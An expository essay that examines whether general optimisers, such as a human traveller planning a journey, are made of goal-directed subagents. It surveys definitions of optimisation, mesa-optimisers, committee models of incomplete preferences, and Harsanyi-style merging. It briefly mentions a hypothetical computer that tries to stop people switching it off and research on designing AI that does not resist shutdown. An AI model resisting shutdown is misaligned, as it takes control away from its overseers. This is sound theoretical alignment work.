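# Whether general optimisers are made of simpler goal-directed optimisers

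## What the question asks

A general optimiser is a process that can steer towards many ends in many settings. Human thinking is the standard example, since the same person can plan a holiday, mend a bicycle and argue over a contract. People who study natural or artificial minds disagree about what such a process consists of. It may be a collection of narrower processes, each pursuing its own end, or a single process that works on whatever end arises.

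Suppose a woman who is hungry, tired and short of money is booking a train to Edinburgh. The cheapest train leaves at 5.40 in the morning, a later one costs twice as much, and a slower route has a long stop in a town with good restaurants. After half an hour of indecision, she buys the later ticket. We might say that part of her wanted sleep, part wanted dinner and part wanted to save money, and that these parts struck a bargain. That could be a literal claim about what her mind contains, or just a convenient way to describe her choice. A third possibility is that her mind does have separate parts, such as an ability to read timetables and an ability to add up fares, but none of them has a goal. We need some definitions to tell these readings apart.

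### Optimisers

An optimiser, in the broad sense, is a process that reliably moves some part of the world, or a choice among options, towards a target from many starting points. This definition draws most on the AI safety researcher Alex Flint. In his essay *The ground of optimization*, he defines an "optimizing system" as a physical system that tends towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, even if it is disturbed along the way.

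One of Flint's examples is a few lines of code that find the square root of two. The program starts from a guess of 1.0, measures the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)² at that guess, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Someone with a debugger can overwrite the guess halfway through and the program will still arrive at 1.41421, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong answer. (Flint counts every number the computer can store as a workable starting point, but from a negative guess the same steps lead to *minus* the square root of two. He does say elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an edge.) A team building a house also qualifies, since the builders will put back a wall if somebody knocks it down. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but does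 nothing to bring back water that has got out.

Flint's definition covers whole systems, and he is wary of asking which part of a system does the optimising. When a robot moves a vase, that part is clearly the robot. A tree cut at the trunk sprouts a new one, so it also clearly tends towards a target, but no one part of it makes the rest grow. Every cell carries a copy of the DNA, and the copies do nothing without the machinery of the cell and the tree around them, so it is hard to single out the DNA as the optimiser. Flint would rather drop the noun "optimiser" and speak only of optimising systems, which seems to go further than his robot example supports. Still, the tree shows that a system can optimise without dividing into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, so we cannot assume that a general optimiser is made of smaller ones.

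This leaves open how a system gets to its target. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process generates candidates, scores each one, and keeps the best, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent checking it. In control, a process gets one attempt, adjusts to feedback as it goes, and changes what it can do next with every action. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path. The traveller is doing selection when she compares tickets on a screen, and mostly control the next morning, when her train is cancelled and a bus is about to leave.

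Selection and control often occur one inside the other. A chess program has to play one game well, which is control, and it does so by searching through many possible moves, which is selection. The search can in turn contain a small control problem, because a clever search has to choose which candidate to examine next and cannot get back the computing time it spends on a poor one. Demski does not claim to have a formal distinction between selection and control. He ends by suggesting that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

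Some writers use "optimiser" for selection only. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A thermostat doesn't do this, and it is the central counter-example in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay that equates search with evaluating several candidates and returning the best. Demski points out that the narrow definition also excludes plants and perhaps guided missiles. The broad definition includes all of these and is more useful here, because a part of a mind might well steer without searching.

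So a thermostat is an optimiser. It is also *retargetable*, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when one input changes and the machinery stays the same, as when someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 21. But it lacks range, because it has one kind of target, acts in one way and works in one kind of place. The traveller can take up "reach Edinburgh by noon", "spend less than £60" or "find out whether the landlord may raise the rent", and can pursue each of them at home, in a station or in an office. She relies on a *world model*, an internal representation from which she can predict the consequences of her actions. A missile may also have a rudimentary world model to track its target, so generality comes in degrees, with no obvious starting point.

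### Goals

Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates what "goal-directed" adds with two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and works out each move by minimax, a procedure that looks ahead through the game on the assumption that the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up every position in a giant table. They play identical games, but if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player is still unbeatable while the table player loses to almost anyone. A process is goal-directed when it changes its behaviour, as circumstances change, in ways that still bring about a particular outcome. Shah doesn't think internal search is a sure sign of this, because an agent could search through all its possible actions for one that begins with the letter A, and he sees no goal in that. He also thinks many people are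 goal-directed without having a goal represented in the brain that they can consult.

Any system's behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be strange enough. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues propose a formal measure that guards against this by letting researchers define candidate goals over states of the environment and leave out the system's own actions. This excludes the most trivial goals, but several others can still fit the same behaviour. A tennis player who wins in straight sets may have aimed to win, to win by a margin, or to win within an hour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses this sort of example, along with technical objections to the formal measure, to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness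 objectively, whether from behaviour or from mechanism. Changing the circumstances helps somewhat, though no finite set of trials will rule out every rival goal. For example, if the opponent slows the match down and the player starts taking risks to finish on time, that is evidence against the player aiming only to win.

### Descriptions and parts

Suppose a friend describes the traveller as a committee with three members, Sleep, Dinner and Savings, and finds that the committee's votes predict which tickets she buys. The friend has found a good *representational decomposition*, which describes a system's behaviour as if several agents produced it and makes no claim about its internal parts. A *mechanistic decomposition* divides the system into parts that exist inside it and that someone could alter separately. The friend's predictions don't show that the three members are such parts, because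 the traveller would buy the same tickets if she had no committee inside her and simply gave each ticket a score, with deductions for each pound spent, each hour of sleep lost and each hour without food.

It is also very easy to describe an agent as a committee. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution and combines several agents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's probabilities to a weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result. Any agent can be factored into any number of distinct subagents (Theorem 11). The paper's example is an agent with desires to eat, sleep and play. Because the theorem holds for every agent and any number of subagents, it cannot be evidence that this particular traveller has three subagents.

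Giving her a sandwich would not settle the question either. Her choice would shift the same way whether the hunger term in her score shrank or the member for Dinner left the meeting. One would have to look at or interfere with what goes on inside her, and then work out what sort of part one had found. A *specialised ability* is a part that does one job. The traveller can read a timetable and estimate how long a walk will take, and an injury might take away one of these skills and spare the other, but neither skill pushes her towards anything. A *subagent* is a goal-directed component of a larger system. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on how training might produce such components, compares the modularity of organs and cells, which carry out largely independent functions, with the more speculative case of cognitive processes that pursue distinct objectives. The essay does not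 treat the existence of subagents in the human brain as settled.

A system can be extremely good at a specialised task without having any aim in the world. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisation, compares two computers in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. One is very fast at solving very large linear programs (problems of finding the best values for many quantities under fixed constraints). The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from switching it off. The first may be the better solver, but only the second pushes its surroundings in a direction. A commenter objected that any running program changes the physical world, if only the matter of its own computer. Skalse agreed that one can see it that way but doubted that doing so was informative.

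Some parts fall between an ability and a subagent. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an agent that may start up other optimisers as subroutines, deliberately or by accident, and then has to keep them weak, contained or aligned with its own goals. Such a subroutine has a target while it runs, but it is harder to say whether that target is its own or belongs to the agent that started it. The same question arises for any search that calls itself on smaller versions of its problem.

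### A working test for a subagent

Three conditions together give a usable test of whether a supposed subagent deserves the name:

- It has an identifiable target, which a researcher can state without simply listing what the part does.
- It adjusts when its usual route is blocked, and gets to the target another way.
- Someone can alter or remove it while the rest of the system keeps working.

Persistence alone is weak evidence for the middle condition, because it may be habit. Finding a *different* route is harder to explain that way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a language model builds a tower of 15 blocks. The tower falls at a preset height, and the model can give up or start again. The paper treats willingness to start again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. It gives a more cautious reading of a related measure, the number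 of times a model keeps measuring a height even though each new measurement adds less information. Language models can get stuck repeating an output, and the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberation.

The last condition guards against a mistake that Flint discusses, following a question from Daniel Filan. The mistake is to conclude that the liver optimises for money because a person without a liver stops earning it. Removing the liver stops nearly everything else as well, so the loss of income is no sign that the liver has a separate pull towards wealth. A short note called *Optimizer* proposes something close to the third condition. It compares two states of a system that differ only in one region, and credits optimisation to that region if one state leads to optimisation and the other does not. According to the note, however, changing several regions together may have an effect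 quite unlike changing each alone, and a region that optimises in one place may stop when its surroundings change. A real subagent could therefore fail the third condition just because it is too entangled with everything around it.

This is a working test, since there is no agreed definition. Shah says he has no theoretical way to separate goals that should count from those that should not. The conditions also come in degrees. The traveller's thermostat has a target, and an electrician can remove it without disturbing the lights. It runs the boiler for longer if someone opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if the boiler breaks.

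Her hunger seems to have a clear target. When she finds the buffet car shut on the journey, she gets off at the next stop and buys a pasty on the platform, so something in her adjusts when the usual route is blocked. But hunger may have supplied only the goal, and she may have found the kiosk using the same planning she used to find the train. In that case, hunger on its own fails the middle condition, however strong it is.

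### The underlying optimiser

That shared planning, if it exists, is an example of an *underlying optimiser*, the machinery that finds ways to reach a target, considered separately from the target itself. A second question is whether anyone must understand this machinery before building an account of goals and decisions. It seems possible to say how the traveller ought to weigh sleep against money without knowing how she finds trains. But what she is able to want may depend on how the machinery represents the world, in which case the account of goals would have to wait. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the goals and rewards. If the brain is divided this way, one can ask which subsystem to study first.

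The term "base optimiser" is confusing here because people can read it in two ways. For Hubinger and colleagues, it is the training or selection process that *produces* a learned system. In machine learning this is usually gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters to improve its score; in their analogy with biology it is evolution. A reader new to the phrase may well take it to mean the base *of* a mind, which is the underlying optimiser. In the traveller's case, the base optimiser in Hubinger's sense is natural selection, while the underlying optimiser is whatever in her head found the 5.40. Someone could understand natural selection completely and still not know how she plans a journey, so "understand the base optimiser first" is very different advice in each sense, and only Hubinger's sense is safe to keep.

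The companion term *mesa-optimiser* causes a similar confusion. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses it for a whole trained network that runs some optimisation process, and warns that it does not mean a subagent. Showing that a network is a mesa-optimiser therefore does not show whether it has goal-directed parts.

### The possible answers

The traveller's mind might be made entirely of subagents. Separate subagents would pursue food, sleep and money, each by its own means. The skill of finding trains would break down into further subagents, and so on until the parts were too simple to have goals. The subagents would then do general planning together, without a separate general planner.

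A general optimiser might be only partly composed of subagents, each with its own goal, alongside machinery that has no goal of its own and serves them all. Many arrangements fit this description. For example, in *Is general intelligence simple*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor suggests that the best way to deal with a varied world may be a general method of *learning* optimisers for particular domains, rather than a single optimisation process or a fixed ensemble of them. On this view, the traveller would have acquired her train-finding optimiser over years of commuting, and would acquire another if she took up sailing.

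A general optimiser might instead be unitary, with a single process that serves every end and takes hunger and tiredness into account along with other things. That process might draw on any number of specialised abilities, but there would be no subagents. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* uses the word more loosely, calling agents unitary when they are practically indivisible, so that humans are unitary but countries are not. The traveller is unitary in this looser sense because nobody can separate her appetite from the rest of her, but she could still have parts that meet all three conditions of the test.

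## Describing one chooser as several

The friend's description of the traveller as a committee of Sleep, Dinner and Savings predicted which tickets she bought. How much this success matters depends on how many patterns of choice no committee could fit. One simple kind of committee can be made to fit any pattern.

### A ranking for every menu

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) starts from a finite list of options and a choice function, which records what someone chooses from every menu drawn from that list. A single ranking of the options explains all of these choices if and only if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes what the person picks.

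Real people fail this test fairly easily. Suppose the 5.40 train costs £30 and allows the traveller four hours' sleep, the slow route costs £45 and allows seven, and the later train costs £60 and allows nine. Her rule is to buy the cheapest ticket, unless it leaves her with less than six hours' sleep, in which case she buys the ticket that allows the most. If the website lists only the slow route and the later train, she takes the slow route. If it lists the 5.40 as well, she takes the later train. No single ranking gives both choices. But two rankings, one by price and one by sleep, explain everything she does, provided that a different ranking can be in charge of each menu. (Kalai and colleagues' own version of this rule is a person who acts morally until it costs him too much, and then acts selfishly.)

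They prove that *n* − 1 rankings are always enough for *n* options, however strange the choices. To see why, pick any option *b* that the person does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other *n* − 1 options, write down a ranking with that option first, *b* second and the rest in any order. If she chooses something other than *b* from some menu, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. If she chooses *b*, the menu can't be the full one, so it lacks at least one other option. The ranking headed by that option explains her choice, because *b* is the highest-ranked option left.

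We know the traveller takes the later train when offered all three tickets, so let *b* be the 5.40. The two rankings are then "later train, 5.40, slow route" and "slow route, 5.40, later train". These fit whatever she chooses from any pair of tickets, and we wrote them down without watching her choose from any pair. There are 24 possible choice functions on three options. We can explain six of them with a single ranking and any of the 24 with two.

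So the existence of a set of rankings that fits someone's choices is no evidence that the person has parts, just as it is no evidence of parts that any agent can be divided into subagents by logarithmic pooling. A small set of rankings is more informative. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, *n*, grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than *n* − 1 rankings can explain approaches zero. For 20 options, the bound in their proof implies that fewer than one choice function in 600 can be explained by fewer than 19 rankings. Choices among 20 options that two rankings explain are therefore very unusual compared with random choices, and there must be some regularity behind them.

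Does the smallest number of rankings at least tell us how many motives there are? Their examples suggest not:

- A guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake needs only one ranking, by size, and the habit of taking the second item on it. But explaining those choices as a series of *best* options takes log₂ *n* rankings, rounded up, so ten for a thousand slices.
- A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale needs more than *n* − 6√*n* rankings, which is over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues think two opposed considerations, balanced against each other every time, might be a better explanation.
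- A traveller who buys the cheapest ticket if it costs under £30, and otherwise the most comfortable one, seems to have two motives. One ranking explains all her choices: the tickets under £30 in order of price, followed by the others in order of comfort.

So the count can be far too high or far too low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude and that it deliberately ignores everything except the choices. They say that if we know the guest is worried about looking greedy, we should add greediness to the description of each slice instead of looking for extra rankings.

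Part of the problem is that only one ranking determines the choice from each menu, whereas the members of a committee normally all have some influence. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* instead studies models that combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the menu. (A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options.) Under an extra assumption about scale, the paper shows that such models generically need at most five "reasons" for every "mistake", where mistakes are measured departures from consistent choice. The number of selves then depends on how erratic the person is, which seems more sensible, but a theorist still calculates it from her choices.

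### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argues for a different sort of committee in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He starts from a family of arguments that any sensible agent must act as if it had a single utility function. The simplest concerns cyclic preferences. If a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she will pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, ending with what she started with and less money. If her preferences have no cycles, according to the argument, we can assign numbers to her options so that she always prefers the higher number.

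Wentworth's counter-example is a financial market. Traders can't easily take money from a market through a cycle of trades, yet economists have found that a market generally has no utility function of its own, because wealth moves between its traders. If the cautious traders did well last year, the market as a whole will hold a different portfolio than if the bold traders had done well, even if every price ends up the same. An outsider who sees only prices will find that the market's preferences depend on its history.

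The usual argument does not rule out *incomplete preferences*, where an agent neither ranks some pair of options nor judges them equally good. In Wentworth's example, an agent prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would accept either swap. Nobody can exploit the agent, because it only swaps for something it prefers, and its preferences contain no cycle.

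We could give the four pizzas numbers that respect all the preferences the agent does have, for example cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both 3. But these numbers imply that the agent would swap pepperoni for mushroom, and it wouldn't. Wentworth suggests thinking of the agent as a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and either can veto a change it considers worse. The committee will trade cheese for any other pizza, and a pizza with either single topping for one with both, but it will make no other trades.

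A committee like this exists for any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. One such committee has a member for every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. The members share every preference the agent has and split on any pair where it has none, so they never agree to swap one option in such a pair for the other. This committee is usually far larger than necessary. The *order dimension* of the preferences is the smallest number of complete rankings such that B is above A in all of them exactly when the agent prefers B to A. For the pizzas it is two, since the rankings "both, mushroom, pepperoni, cheese" and "both, pepperoni, mushroom, cheese" disagree only about the single toppings. With infinitely many options, the order dimension can be infinite.

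Wentworth deals with history in the same way. Suppose an agent prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia", which look the same from outside. There is no direct route from one to the other, so the agent has no preference between them, and the committee model then applies. In a market, the hidden part of the state is who owns what.

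Wentworth's committee is a bit more demanding than a collection of rankings used in turn, because it can't describe a chooser with cyclic preferences. Splitting states weakens this restriction. If every possible history gets its own state, no state recurs, so there can't be any cycles. Someone who pays to end up back where she started now counts as preferring "pepperoni, after an interesting afternoon" to the pepperoni she had at lunch. The theorem has content only if we decide in advance which differences in history may count.

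A plainer difficulty is that one motive can produce a committee of two. Suppose a man cares only about the price of his ticket, but doesn't notice differences of £5 or less. He prefers a £20 ticket to a £28 one. He has no preference between £20 and £24, or between £24 and £28, so in those cases he keeps the ticket he has. These preferences are incomplete, and their order dimension is two. One member of the committee ranks the tickets £24, £20, £28 and the other ranks them £20, £28, £24. The first member puts the £24 ticket on top, but we have no good reason to look for a part of the man's brain that especially likes £24 tickets.

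### Committees under risk

Wentworth's argument covers only outcomes that are certain, and he describes the extension to uncertainty as wide open. Economists had already settled a related case. In ordinary expected utility theory, an agent compares *lotteries*, lists of prizes with a probability for each, and a few axioms imply that it prefers whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average utility. One of these axioms, completeness, requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory that does not assume completeness.

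The neatest modern result is the expected multi-utility theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Take an agent that satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness, and suppose that the set of prizes is mathematically well behaved (any finite list will do). Then there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*,

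*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*,

where E*ₚ*[*u*] is the average of *u* over the prizes in *p*, weighted by their probabilities. If *U* contains one function for money and one for sleep, the traveller will swap a ticket for a risky alternative only if she expects to lose neither money nor sleep by it. This is the veto committee again, except that each member now cares about averages.

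Dubra and colleagues also show that the set of utilities is unique "in a well-defined sense", but this doesn't quite let us count the committee's members. If the member who cares about money and the member who cares about sleep both approve of a swap, so would any member who cares about a weighted mixture of the two. We could therefore add a third member who cares equally about each, or a thousand with different weightings, without changing any of the committee's decisions. Uniqueness applies to the whole family of utilities that these mixtures generate. And such a family might describe one person with one set of values who has never worked out how many pounds an hour of sleep is worth to her.

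Wentworth's open problem concerns agents that have their own probabilities as well as their own utilities, and that may depend on their history. Nau addresses part of this problem in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. He drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and gets a convex set of expected utilities, in which the worth of a prize can depend on the state of the world. Only one of these expected utilities has to separate cleanly into beliefs and desires. Making them all separate requires a stronger axiom. So even a well-behaved chooser might be equivalent to a committee most of whose members don't have separate beliefs and desires, which makes them rather unlike agents.

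### Contracts between members

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about the committee. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that its members would do better to make a deal. Soares gives his version of a conversation with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), presents the argument.

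Suppose a committee of two will receive one of two equally likely offers. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would lower the first's by 1 and raise the second's by 3. If both members have a veto, one of them will block whichever offer arrives, and neither will gain or lose anything. But before they know which offer is coming, they could sign a contract to accept either. Each would then have an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, which is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = +1 on average, so by their own standards both are better off signing.

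After signing, the committee behaves as a single agent would if it maximised the sum of the two utilities, since each offer raises the sum by 2. It also behaves like a maximiser of many other weighted sums. Any weight on the first member between a quarter and three quarters, with the remainder on the second, leads to the same decisions. (Harsanyi's theorem on when a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities is the general result here.)

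If the (+3, −1) offer has a probability of 90 per cent, the second member would lose 0.6 on average under the simple contract, so she would refuse to sign. The members can solve this by drawing lots when they sign. For example, they could agree that the committee will always accept the (−1, +3) offer, but will accept the (+3, −1) offer only if a draw with a one-in-five chance succeeds. The first member then expects 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = +0.44, and the second expects 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.9 = +0.12. Once they have drawn lots, the committee again follows a policy that some single maximiser would follow.

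John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of choosing pizza toppings together when trades are offered at random. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John therefore vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So each agrees to give up his veto, and they draw lots to keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

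They generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A and can't compare some third option C with either. They argue that such an agent can fill in its missing preferences at random in a way that moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones. If an agent has no such trio of options, its preferences already fit a single utility function. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no reason to change. They offer this as an intuitive argument and hope somebody else will make it rigorous.

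The deal needs a binding contract, because whichever member is about to lose 1 would still like to use her veto. The members also need roughly the same beliefs about which offers are coming. If each thinks the offer that hurts her has a probability of 80 per cent, each expects to lose 0.2 by signing, and there is no deal (though Wentworth and Lorell point out that people who disagree about probabilities can also bet with each other). Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their members are strangely inconsistent, thinking hard about the future when signing the contract and not at all when trading. They suggest that this might be realistic if a designer, or evolution, adjusts the preferences beforehand and the agent merely acts on them.

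The two essays also define failure differently. The veto committee never accepts a sure loss, and the later essay doesn't show otherwise. It does miss available gains, which is bad in a competitive setting but isn't exploitation in the original sense.

### Planning ahead instead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to design AI systems that neither resist shutdown nor try to cause it. That design could fail if capable agents tend to complete their preferences. Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto rule under which the agent turns down any offer that one of its utility functions ranks below what it has now. He agreed that this rule leads to missed gains, but argued that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to follow it.

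Suppose the traveller has a ticket for the slow route and can't decide between that and the later train. A man will offer to swap her ticket for the later train, and if she accepts, his sister will offer to swap it back for the slow route plus a £5 meal voucher. She prefers the slow route with the voucher to the slow route without it, but she can't decide between the slow route with the voucher and the later train either. Under the short-sighted veto rule, she turns the man down and never gets the second offer. If she looks ahead, she sees that she can end up with the slow route alone, the later train, or the slow route with the voucher. The last is better than the first, so she rules out keeping her ticket. She can then take either of the other two, and she still hasn't decided how the slow route compares with the later train.

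Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this kind of planning into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now and was not strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. The backward-looking part matters if the swaps come in the opposite order. Suppose the traveller starts with the slow route *and* the voucher, swaps them for the later train, and then gets an offer of the slow route without the voucher. On its own, this last swap is acceptable, because she can't rank the two tickets. But the rule forbids it, because it would leave her with something strictly worse than what she started with.

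Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule and works backwards from its last possible decision to its first never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The main assumptions are that the agent's preferences stay the same over time and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The proof does not require complete preferences, so it contradicts the claim that only utility maximisers avoid bad strategies.

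A single agent that cares about both quantities, with no fixed rate of exchange between them, could also face the earlier offers of (+3, −1) and (−1, +3). Before the offer arrives, it has four possible plans. Refusing both offers gives an average of (0, 0), accepting both gives (+1, +1), and accepting only one gives (+1.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, +1.5). Accepting both is better than refusing both in each respect, so the agent drops the plan of refusing both. The other three remain acceptable. If it plans to accept both and the (+3, −1) offer arrives, it doesn't prefer refusing, so it has no reason to abandon the plan. It therefore doesn't need a contract, unlike a committee with real members, where the member who is about to lose 1 wants to back out.

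There remains a worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, that an agent following this rule might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. When the agent knows what decisions lie ahead, he argues informally that this won't happen. If a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay. When the agent discovers new decisions along the way, he has theorems. If the new decisions bring no new options, its choices stay as free as they were. If they do bring new options, some choices may close, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, with comparisons possible inside each group and never between groups. Then at least one option from each group always remains acceptable. (He leaves out cases that combine unforeseen decisions with chance events.)

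In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. On this view, the rule does all the trammelling at once, before the agent acts. Petersen replied that an agent facing the same options on another day might pick a different plan, which it would not do if it had a settled preference.

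Petersen seems to be right about what the agent prefers, and we could check by taking £1 off the price of the later train. If the traveller had merely been indifferent between the later train and the slow route with a voucher, she would now take the later train every time. If she still sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, she has a real gap in her preferences. But Wentworth is also right that we could watch her make one long journey and be able to explain everything she did with a single utility function. Which point matters more depends on whether we want to know what she would do across many occasions or on this one.

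### From choices to parts

The short-sighted veto rule is the main reason an agent with incomplete preferences ends up with bad strategies. A committee stuck with that rule has a reason to strike a deal, and if its members can bind themselves to the deal, the committee may well come to look like a single maximiser. An agent that plans ahead can keep the gaps in its preferences without falling into bad strategies. These conclusions are about behaviour, and they hold whether or not the agent has any parts.

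Binding contracts also make it harder to infer an agent's parts from its behaviour. Two subagents with such a contract can make the same choices as one process with a single score, so a consistent chooser may still consist of several subagents. Conversely, the man who doesn't notice £5 makes the same choices as a veto committee, though he has only one motive.

We would learn more by interfering with the agent. If we could stop the contract from binding, the committee would go back to blocking offers, whereas a single agent with a plan would have no contract to break. Removing one member would be a weaker test, as with the traveller's sandwich, because deleting a term from a single score would have the same effect. We also couldn't check whether a member finds another way to its target, because members can only vote in these models.

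In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines an AI that scans every connection in a human brain and works out the preferences it contains. He doubts that either a single general optimiser or several negotiating with each other would be the complete picture, but he would bet on several over one. He may be right, but his theorem doesn't favour that bet, because it also lets us describe a single optimiser as a committee. And if he and Lorell are right about contracts, the choices of a person whose brain is full of skilled negotiators are among the least likely to reveal the negotiation.

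## Combining several agents into one

A company, a married couple and a crew of builders all consist of people with goals of their own, yet we often treat each group as a single agent. We say that the company wants a larger share of the market, or that the couple has decided to move to Leeds. It is not obvious when several agents together form another agent, or what sort of agent it would be. If few arrangements of subagents can choose as a single agent, that would limit how a mind made of subagents could work.

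### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result on this question in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group is an expected utility maximiser, that the group is one too, and that they all agree about the probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions,

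*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *wₙuₙ*,

plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. If the group also prefers any lottery that at least one member prefers and no member disprefers, we can take all the weights to be positive.

The proof starts with the list of the members' expected utilities for each lottery. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, and therefore so is the group, so the group's score can depend only on the list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two. The group's score is also the average of its scores for the two, because the group is an expected utility maximiser too. A score that depends only on the list and preserves averages must be a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, plus a constant.

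The theorem starts from a group that already maximises expected utility, so it gives no reason to think that any group does.

### A cake problem

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work independently on the theory of agents, thinks weighted sums of utilities are too restrictive. In his example, Alice and Bob each want as many cakes as possible, value the tenth as much as the first, and plan to merge into one expected utility maximiser. The merged agent will give every cake to the person whose utility has more weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the cakes, and a tiny bribe could make it give them all to one person. Alice and Bob can't make it care about fairness, because neither of their utility functions includes it.

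Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to both of those outcomes, since the toss is worth the average of the two. Scott Garrabrant would therefore give up the independence axiom, which implies that an agent indifferent between two prizes values a coin toss between them the same as either prize. One rule that breaks this axiom is to rank options by the product of the members' expected utilities. With ten cakes, giving them all to Alice or all to Bob scores 10 × 0 = 0, but a coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25. Whoever loses the toss still has a strong incentive to back out.

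Some of Ngo's readers replied that merging is a better deal than his example suggests. Suppose Alice and Bob have £20 each, and tomorrow a delivered cake will cost £2 for one of them and £4 for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. Separately, each expects 7.5 cakes, the average of ten and five. If they pool their money and spend all £40 at the lower price, one of them will get twenty cakes and the other none, so each expects ten. People who value every cake equally should both want this deal, and the agent that carries it out maximises the total number of cakes.

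If each extra cake adds less utility than the last, the merged agent will share the cakes even without any concern for fairness. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, giving all ten to one person produces a total utility of 3.16, while giving five to each produces 4.47.

Alice and Bob should choose an efficient merger, meaning one where no other merger would be better for both. Each possible merger is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can toss a coin between any two mergers, the set of points is convex (its edge has no dents). Because the set is convex, every efficient merger, which lies on its upper edge, maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Where the edge is straight, as it is with ten identical cakes, Alice and Bob may have to draw lots before they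 merge, like the members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee.

Ngo accepts this reasoning but says it fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. If Bob's cakes usually cost more to deliver, he will ask for a larger weight before he agrees to merge, so each of them has a reason to exaggerate their delivery costs. As with the committee's contract, whoever is unlucky will want to back out once tomorrow's prices are known. Outsiders can also interfere. A friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and Bob's money would then be spent on feeding Alice.

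Letting Alice and Bob inspect each other's minds would make lying harder, but it might not be enough. Suppose Alice claims that she deserves more cake because she gets furious without it. If Bob plans to check, she could make herself someone who does get furious.

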